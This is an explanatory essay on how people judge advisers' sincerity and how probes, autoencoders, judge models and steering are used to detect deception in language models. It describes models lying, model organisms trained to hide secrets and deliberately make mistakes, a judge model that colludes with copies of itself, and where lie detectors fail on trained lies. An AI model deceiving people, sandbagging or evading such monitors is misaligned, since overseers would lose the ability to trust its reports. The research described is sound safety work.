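# Reading an AI model's internal states as evidence of its sincerity and aims

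## How do non-experts judge whether an expert is sincere?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many of the questions that people used to take to doctors, lawyers and accountants. Someone who relies on such an answer may wonder whether the model believes what it says and what it is aiming for. People have always had to ask this about human advisers, and they have had to judge from what they could observe, because nobody can inspect an adviser's motives directly. With a model, engineers can also record the numbers it computes while it produces an answer. Over the past few years, researchers have built tools that search those numbers for signs of lying or of a hidden aim. How much such tools could add depends on how well people judge sincerity without them, so this section starts with human advisers.

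Philosophers call the human case the novice/expert problem, and most discuss it in the form Alvin Goldman gave it in *Experts* (2001). A novice here is someone who cannot judge a claim on its merits, because they have no opinion in the field or do not trust the one they have. When two experts contradict each other, a scientist in the same field could test both claims against what she already believes, but a novice cannot, and so must assess the experts themselves. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is.

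Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use. The novice can watch the experts argue and notice which of them keeps answering objections. The novice can count the other experts on each side, although more experts add weight only if they reached their views somewhat independently. People who know the field can vouch for an expert, in person or through degrees and licences. The novice can look for interests and biases that might distort what the expert says. The novice can also check the expert's past answers, at least where later events have made the truth clear to everyone.

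Much of this evidence bears on competence, and a competent expert can still mislead. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Alexander Guerrero separates the question of whether a person is an expert from the question of whether that person believes their testimony is the truest thing they can say on the topic. Credentials help very little with the second question. A source (the person or model whose statements the novice must assess) is sincere if it says only what it believes and does not try to create a false belief in the hearer. The second condition matters because, as Guerrero notes, people can manipulate each other with well-chosen true statements.

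Guerrero's chapter is about what he calls strategic expertise contexts, which meet four conditions. One party knows much less than the other, and both know it. The gap comes from the other party's expertise. The expert's interests do not fully match the novice's. This mismatch gives the novice at least some reason to withhold trust. For example, a doctor may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was nobody's fault, and a scientist may want a grant. Neither is necessarily deceiving anyone, but the patient and the funder have to take the possibility seriously.

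Guerrero thinks philosophers are wrong to treat a stranger giving directions as the normal case of testimony. The stranger has no reason to mislead, and the traveller has no special reason to doubt. In a strategic context, where an expert may have reason to mislead, Guerrero argues that the expert's bare word does not give a novice knowledge even when it is true. The argument relies on a common condition on knowledge, that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. A patient who happens to have a candid doctor could easily have had one who was not candid, and would not have noticed the difference.

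### Interests and biases

Goldman states a cautious rule for the fourth kind of evidence. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the rival is, and no other ground for preferring either, then the novice is justified in trusting the rival more. Goldman takes this from the common-sense idea that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's word counts for less. The rule is also practical, since who pays an expert is often one of the easier things for an outsider to find out.

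Goldman gives an example from cancer medicine. In 1999 Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published analyses of new cancer drugs by funding source. They found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

That gap is large, and a novice who knows about it should discount a company-funded endorsement. It is much less help in judging any single author, because 62% of the nonprofit studies also avoided an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 95% of the company-funded ones. If both groups had examined the same drugs and asked the same questions, then about 65 of every 100 company-funded studies that avoided an unfavourable conclusion would have done so whoever funded them. The figures do not identify the other 35, or show whether anyone involved in them slanted a result on purpose.

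Industry-funded and nonprofit-funded studies were probably designed to answer different questions. Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues (2003), in *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations*, examined 150 economic studies of cancer care and found that industry-funded ones were 1.86 times as likely to reach a positive conclusion about costs. They were also 2.56 times as likely to be cost-minimisation analyses, which compare only the costs of treatments with equal medical benefit. A company has every reason to fund such a comparison if it expects its treatment to be cheapest, and can otherwise choose not to. Each study's researchers may still have reported their results honestly. Hartmann and colleagues add that members of Friedberg's group later moderated their conclusion after finding that the two kinds of study reported their data differently,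 which might explain part of the gap.

*Sponsorship bias in oncology cost effectiveness analysis* reports the same pattern in a much larger set of 1,537 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, about a quarter of them sponsored by industry. The odds that a study put the cost of a treatment below $50,000 per year of life in good health were 1.91 times as high when industry paid, and the odds that it put the cost below $150,000 were 3.53 times as high. A novice would be foolish to ignore funding, but it is evidence of a tendency across hundreds of studies, and individual authors and sponsors could produce that tendency in several quite different ways.

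### Lying and sincere distortion

Goldman distinguishes two ways an interest can corrupt an expert's testimony. The expert may lie, or may sincerely hold a belief that the interest has distorted. Goldman mentions a witness whom defendants regularly hire in a certain type of civil suit, and whose future work depends on performing well in the current case. Such a witness has a motive to lie, but the same motive may instead lead the witness to believe that the defence's case is stronger than it is.

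An experiment with forensic experts suggests how strong the second effect can be. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' case files on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Everyone scored the same three main files. A lawyer who was in on the experiment told half of the experts that they were working for the prosecution and the other half that they were working for the defence, and talked to them for 15 minutes.

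Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports the scores on one of the instruments, a psychopathy checklist. In research settings, two raters using it come within two points of each other 92% of the time. The prosecution group averaged about three points higher than the defence group on all three files. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, much as a trial would. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, though ordinary variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

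The experts' views of themselves matter at least as much. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Pacific Standard reports that they generally named someone else: people in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Some of the 108 may have knowingly slanted their scores. But if most were as sincere as they seem to have been, a perfect lie detector would have passed them even though their scores were skewed.

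Because the researchers decided which side each expert worked for, the gap cannot come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them, as it can in real trials. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on a legal blog, lists the outlier, an expert whom a litigant chooses for a fringe opinion that happens to suit the case, alongside the hired gun and the unconscious team player. The fee may have had no effect on the outlier's opinion, but the litigant's interest still influenced the choice of witness. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) points out that data from actual cases show that experts lean towards the side that hired them, but not why.

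A juror is in an even worse position, with only one witness and one fact about who is paying. This is why evidence about a person's interests is circumstantial. A funding source or a past pattern establishes that someone had a reason to deceive, but not that they deceived anyone on this occasion, and many people with a reason to lie tell the truth.

### Why disclosure does not settle it

Guerrero doubts that fuller disclosure of interests would close the gap. Almost every expert has something to disclose once the list includes prestige, power and the wish to be believed, and in many cases the novice already knows about the interest, as customers know that mechanics earn money from repairs. Where every available expert has the same interest, disclosure does not help the novice choose among them. Goldman concedes that novices will also struggle to notice a bias that runs through a whole field,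 because the other experts who might have warned them are biased too.

Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), develops the objection using the dispute over climate change. Many people dismiss climate sceptics for having financial incentives to deceive. The sceptics say the same of climate scientists, who depend on grants and want the esteem of their colleagues. Defenders of the scientists often reply that anyone who overturned the consensus would win enormous rewards. Levy answers that gathering the evidence would take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, and that the pressures in dispute could stop such work from starting. He argues that novices cannot tell which pressures distort the field more, because they do not know how the field works, though he does not believe that the two sides are equally compromised.

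Goldman's rule still holds despite Levy's argument, because it covers only cases where one expert has a visible bias and the other has none. But Levy's argument means that the rule applies to fewer disputes, since after a few years of public dispute, each side can usually accuse the other of being biased by some interest.

Other outward signs have their own weaknesses. Manner and fluency are easy to coach. Guerrero values records of faked data or of quotations taken out of context, which bear directly on honesty, but a novice will find no such record for most experts. Sometimes non-experts don't need to judge sincerity at all. Guerrero recalls that the Chinese officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000 were on board an aeroplane when the new year began, so their own safety depended on their work. But such an arrangement needs an outcome that everyone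 can see, and much expert advice has none.

### What there is to inspect in a language model

A novice who consults a language model can also collect circumstantial evidence, and how these systems work explains where to look for it. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

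Each computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms the lists and passes the results to the next layer. These lists are the activations, and in a large model each one is thousands of numbers long. How a layer transforms them depends on the weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text the model is processing.

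A model is first trained to predict enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or with rewards for preferred answers, then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It can also alter the model's aims, meaning the outcomes its behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the model states them. A business that deploys the model can then add a system prompt, a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that is placed before the conversation. A shop's system prompt might tell the model to favour the shop's own brand. Someone who found that prompt would have good reason to expect slanted advice but no proof that this particular advice is slanted, much like the juror who learns who hired the psychologist.

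Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is often informative, but it is text the model produces rather than a direct view of its internal states, and it can leave out whatever drove the answer.

Goldman writes that a novice choosing between two speakers cannot appeal to "any inaccessible justification lodged in the heads of the speakers". He was referring to the experts' reasons, but a human expert's motives are inaccessible too. By contrast, anyone who runs a model on their own computers can save its activations at each layer for each token of an answer. Can these activations reveal a model's motives in a way that a human expert's face and record cannot?

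## How can a model's internal states be read for signs of deception?

The numbers in a saved activation are unlabelled, so anyone looking for deception in them should first have some reason to expect it to leave a trace there. The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, gives one in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). A model could learn to deny having a hidden goal by reflex, but one that lies only when it is likely to get away with it, or that produces plausible excuses for odd behaviour, probably needs to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. If so, a lie detector (any method that classifies a model's statement as a lie or not) could look for those representations.

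### The linear probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from one layer while the model produces statements known to be honest, and again while it produces known lies, then fits the probe to separate the two sets.

Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, and that the honest examples averaged (1, 0) and the lies (3, 1). Subtracting the first average from the second gives a direction, w = (2, 1), which points from the honest examples towards the lies. To score a new activation h, the probe multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in w and adds the results, which is written w·h. The honest average scores 2 and the lying average scores 7, so the boundary halfway between them is 4.5. An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 6, which is on the lying side. The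 usual formula is w·h + b, where the constant b moves the boundary to zero. Here b is −4.5, so the new activation scores 1.5, and the probe flags anything above zero.

On a graph, the points that score 4.5 form a straight line at right angles to w. In a real model the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes two common alternatives for choosing w. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and logistic regression finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable.

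The halfway point is rarely the best place for the boundary, because a detector can both miss lies and flag honest statements. Its true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest statements it flags. A detector that flags 80 of 100 lies and 3 of 100 honest statements has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. That 3% would be a serious problem for a chatbot that gives a million honest answers a day, since it would mean 30,000 false alarms a day.

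Researchers therefore often run the probe on a large collection of ordinary answers, which they assume to be honest, and set the threshold so that the probe flags only about 1% of them. If that meant raising the threshold in the toy case from 4.5 to 6.5, the activation that scored 6 would now pass as honest, only because the researchers tolerate fewer false alarms. The 1% rate also holds only for text similar to the answers used to set the threshold.

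A positive result means only that an activation falls past the threshold along w, on the side of the lying examples. Whether this indicates lying depends on what else distinguished the two sets of examples. If most of the lies were about geography, w might partly point towards geography.

### Probes for the truth of a statement

Researchers built the early probes to separate true statements from false ones. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34 instead of 1. They fed each sentence to a model, recorded the activations at one layer and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the sentence was true.

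They tested the classifier only on topics left out of its training, because a classifier that had only picked up patterns in sentences about animals would fail on cities. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. But the labels recorded whether a sentence was true, which may differ from whether the model represented it as true if the model hadn't learned the fact. There is also evidence that the classifier detected something narrower than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that probes of this type misclassified the negations of sentences from the probes' own training set, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

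A few months before Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train a truth probe without labels. The method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", writes it out once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records an activation for each version. The two activations differ partly because the final words differ. To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and does the same for the "no" activations.

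A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call this p for the "yes" version and q for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when p and q add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 for every statement, so the second term, the square of the smaller probability, penalises probabilities near 0.5. Two probabilities of 0.5 produce a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 produce a penalty of 0.01. The resulting probe sorts answers into two groups, but the formula doesn't determine which group is the true one.

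Across five models, this probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. In a test more relevant to deception, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the models to keep giving wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, which suggests that the correct answers were still present in the model's activations when its output was wrong.

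The method's weakness is that properties other than truth also flip between a statement and its negation. For example, if a passage mentions that Alice thinks cats are reptiles, whether Alice would agree with the statement flips too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out more generally that after the researcher removes the difference between "yes" and "no", the most prominent remaining difference may not be the model's knowledge.

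In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data and found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth along a single direction. Their preferred probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. This is the same calculation as in the toy case, but with different labels.

A truth probe classifies a sentence as false when the model's activation for it resembles the activations for false sentences in the probe's training data. But the sentence may be a joke or a line of dialogue in a story rather than a lie. A truth probe would also fail to flag an adviser who misleads people with carefully chosen facts, so it can detect at most some kinds of insincerity.

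### Probes for deceptive intent

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to respond to the intention to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues describe the method. The researcher takes a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserts it as the model's reply under two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. The reply is identical under both, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The researcher also discards the last five tokens, which cuts the reply off at about "The blue whale is the", before it is true or false. Logistic regression then finds the direction that best separates the two sets of activations.

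To judge a real answer, the probe scores every token and averages the scores. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the code released with the probe set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across many answers, rather than the average scores to which the threshold is applied. When they used the averages instead, the share of lies caught in one set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

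A positive result from these probes means that the activations resemble those a model produces when instructed to play a deceptive person. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, which is not very surprising, since the training examples themselves involve pretending.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes respond to intent more than to subject matter. But different instructions produced probes for different kinds of deception. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure worked best on one test in which models faced pressure to lie, and instructions about concealment worked well on a test of deliberate underperformance.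 A report that a "deception probe" has flagged an answer is therefore incomplete without the instructions used to train the probe.

### Probes read after asking "did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained a probe to distinguish lies from honest answers using a model's activations when it is asked whether it lied. They told the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked it which country a famous city is in. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie, so that a wrong answer was unlikely to be a mistake. Then they asked whether it had lied in its last message, and trained the probe on the activation at the token where it answered yes or no. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers followed by the same question.

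A model that follows the instruction to lie and then deny it answers "no" when asked whether it lied, just as an honest model does. The probe therefore can't tell them apart by that reply and has to use some other difference in the activations. Cooney and colleagues also removed cases where a model had answered honestly but then confessed to lying.

A positive result means that the model's state as it answers the accusation resembles its state after lies it was instructed to tell. The reading therefore describes the model shortly after it made the statement being tested. By then the model can process the whole statement, and what it computes about the statement may have played no part in producing it.

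### Detectors that do not use activations

Other detectors work from a model's outputs alone. In 2023 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues devised one that asks a model 50 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspect statement. For each question, the detector records the model's log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A classifier then compares these 50 numbers with the patterns that follow known lies and known honest answers. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this detector and trained it on answers to science questions that the model could answer correctly when not told to lie.

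A positive result means only that the 50 answers to unrelated questions, taken together, resemble those the model gives after lying on instruction. No single answer indicates a lie. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", but not its activations.

A more familiar approach is to have another model judge the transcript. Cooney and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation, including the chain of thought. It did not see the system prompt, which might have contained an instruction to lie. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and they counted a score of 8 or more as a lie. A positive result from this judge is an assessment of text, so it depends on how much of the tested model's real reasoning was written down.

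A model used as a judge must also be trustworthy. To show how one could fail, the FAR.AI team trained a model that gave accurate safety verdicts on almost everything, but always approved transcripts in which a copy of itself had helped with bioweapons. A linear probe could not collude in this way, because it only computes a weighted sum of a model's activations.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

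Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe. A sparse autoencoder instead produces many directions without being given a topic, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain the method clearly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has many units, and training penalises the network for using more than a few at once. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature. For example, the network might rebuild one activation as five parts of one feature plus two parts of another, with every other feature at zero. Researchers use more features than there are numbers in the activation because they suspect that models store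 many more concepts than that, in overlapping directions.

The output for a given token is a list of active features and their strengths. The features have no names at first, and training does not reward the network for finding meaningful ones. A person or another model labels a feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Researchers can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. But as Šekrst and Geld explain, a label can pass this test and then fail on a different kind of text, because it may describe something that often accompanies what the feature responds to, not the thing itself.

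If a feature labelled "deception" is active, the activation contains some amount of a direction that was also strong in texts a reader associated with deception. That might happen when a model is deceiving someone, but also when it is summarising a spy novel or explaining to a pensioner how a phone scam works.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method uses two modified copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer is given a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation inserted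 where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation.

The reconstructor learns to reduce the difference between the rebuilt activation and the original, and the verbalizer learns by trial and error to write descriptions that help it do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length, so that only its direction counts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the resulting reward as −2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the original and rebuilt activations. The reward is 0 if they point the same way and −2 if they are at right angles.

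Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. A system that ignored the description and always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The Claude versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions fluent, but it also means that the words they use for a model's thoughts come partly from another model's guesses.

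The verbalizer can also produce false details. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public introduction to the method, one description of a short poem quotes a phrase about a white jacket that isn't in the poem. A reader can catch this error by checking the poem, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other means. Describing every activation would also take a lot of computation, since the verbalizer generates up to about 500 tokens for each one.

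Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a description includes two claims, that the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, the second could be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text the model was reading.

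Other results support the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev. Its descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that everything they measured improved early in training. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how a model reached its answer to a maths problem.

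A more radical objection is that the verbalizer might only be paraphrasing the text near the activation, and so add nothing to the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this objection in one setting. It uses model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Each had learned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. When three of these models were given exactly the same text, the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so its answers cannot have come from the text alone.

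A trained verbalizer may describe an activation by writing that the model is trying to avoid detection. Strictly, this shows that the verbalizer produced those words from the activation and that another network could approximately rebuild the activation from the whole description. This is some evidence about the model's aims, but weaker than the wording suggests. Activation oracles, a related kind of tool, answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model thinks someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions than to such answers, because a question can suggest its own answer.

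### Steering

All of these methods only observe the model, so they can pick up a by-product that has no effect on its behaviour. Steering tests for this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too. In the toy case, adding w = (2, 1) to the honest average (1, 0) gives the lying average, (3, 1). If w captures something the model uses when it lies, adding w while the model writes should make lies more common, and subtracting it should make them less common.

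Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced California's capital.

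Researchers can also steer with an edited description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then replaced the model's activation h with

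h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets how strong the push is. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines came out garbled.

A failed attempt at steering is hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation instead of adding to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the intervention on Opus may have been at the wrong layer.

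Successful steering shows that an internal state affects the output, but it may not show what that state is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations on a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt without one. Adding this direction made the verbalizer mention testing more often, and subtracting it made the verbalizer mention testing less often. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial would respond to this steering in the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

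## How accurate are lie detectors for language models?

The probe for deceptive intent performed very well when it appeared in 2025. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in several scenarios where the model deceived someone. These included playing a dishonest car salesman, hiding that it had traded on an insider tip, and pretending during a safety test to have forgotten dangerous knowledge. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still didn't think it was good enough to be a robust defence, and noted that it sometimes responded to deception as a topic.

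At least one of these figures was too high. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published results only by repeating the error in setting the threshold described in the previous section. Without that error, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing scenarios instead of 96%. They give no corrected figure for the other scenarios, so the 73.2% may not apply to insider trading or the safety test.

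### Two ways to score a detector

The correction changed the threshold but not the probe's scores. This matters for nearly every result below because only some measures of accuracy depend on the threshold.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag. A detector that flags 80% of lies and 3% of honest statements has a balanced accuracy of (80% + 97%) / 2 = 88.5%, or 0.885. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

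AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose three lies score 3, 5 and 9, and two honest statements score 1 and 4. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a lie with an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score honest statements higher than lies.

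In this example, a threshold of 10 would pass all five statements. Balanced accuracy would then be 0.5, although the AUROC is still 0.83. A high AUROC shows that some threshold would work fairly well, but not that anyone has found it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, which the calibration error does not affect.

### Thirty-one models told to lie

Llama 3.3 70B is weak by current standards, and a result on one model may not carry over to others. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues published a much broader test of 31 models with publicly available weights, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

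The researchers used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each model then answered every question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that led it to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. There were 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. This produced about 5,000 answers per model.

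Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the intent probe, 0.82 for the "did you lie?" probe and 0.81 for the detector that asks unrelated questions. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 that raised false alarms on 1% of honest answers would catch 69% of lies. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. That is somewhat reassuring, since more capable models might have lied in ways that are harder to detect. But these models were lying on request and had no reason to hide their lies from a probe.

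The judge that reads the chain of thought scored 0.95 or more on most of the stronger models. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, the judge scored only 0.53, while the intent probe scored 0.84. This is one of the clearest cases in which activations provided evidence that the transcript did not, because a false answer to a trivia question looks much the same whether the model is lying or mistaken.

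### Thirteen models trained to lie

An auditor would be more worried about a model that learned a secret during training and hid it without being told to. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately makes plausible mistakes on maths questions, but only in English. Others invent citations about AI safety or subtly promote themselves over rival models.

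To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret and had the model answer about 2,000 questions while following it. Another model edited the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the questions and edited answers, without the system prompt, so that it would behave this way without being told to. To test each organism, they asked it directly about its secret and about similar matters on which it had nothing to hide, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour.

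The table shows balanced accuracy. The middle column gives the separate scores of the two Qwen models before they were trained to lie.

| Detector | Instructed lies, reported median | Instructed lies, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent probe | 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
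| Chain-of-thought judge | not given | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |

Cooney and colleagues say the reported medians come from the same models as the organisms, but these medians don't match the separate scores and are closer to the medians for all 31 models. The reported figures may therefore understate how much the "did you lie?" probe's score fell. They show a drop from 0.81 to 0.65, but the probe averaged about 0.91 on the two Qwen models.

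The AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the intent probe, from 0.87 to 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe, and from 0.93 to 0.62 for the unrelated questions. So the two probes were equally good at ranking the trained lies above honest answers, and the "did you lie?" probe had higher balanced accuracy because its threshold suited these answers better. Moving the intent probe's threshold would recover some of its accuracy, but an auditor would need similar answers already known to be honest to do that.

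A different caution applies to the judge's 0.82. Cooney and colleagues trained the organisms to reason openly about the secret before denying it, and discarded transcripts in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret. They did this to get evidence that the organisms held the beliefs they denied, but they acknowledge that it also favours a judge that reads the reasoning. A model that left its secret out of its chain of thought would be much harder for such a judge to catch.

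### Why trained lies might look different inside a model

When a model lies because its prompt tells it to, the instruction stays in its context throughout the answer. The activations at each token can therefore carry information about the instruction as well as the true answer, so a probe trained on such examples may mostly detect the instruction.

After fine-tuning, the model denies without being instructed to, because the tendency is now in its weights. It might still retrieve the truth and then suppress it, which would probably resemble an instructed lie. But the question might instead trigger the denial directly, much as a receptionist says that the manager is in a meeting without thinking about whether it's true. A probe may then have very little to detect. Cooney and colleagues retrained the probes on each organism, which should have accounted for general changes in its activations,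 but the training examples were still instructed lies.

They also ran a control on the gender secret, in which they gave the original Qwen 3.5 the system prompt describing the secret, without any fine-tuning. The intent probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so these two detectors failed even when the lie came from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 and the chain-of-thought judge 0.86 to 0.90, and both did worse only when the same behaviour came from training. The trained lies in the headline comparison therefore differed from the instructed ones in two ways, because they were about secrets rather than trivia and came from training rather than prompts. The evidence that training itself lowered the scores covers only two of the four detectors and comes from one secret in one model.

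The missing instruction may not be the main problem. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that contained a true fact and a reason to hide it, but no instruction to deceive. A probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on the resulting spontaneous lies, not far below the 0.934 of a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The spontaneous probe scored 0.980 on instructed lies. The directions for the two kinds of lie were about 60 degrees apart, while unrelated directions in such a large space are almost exactly at right angles.

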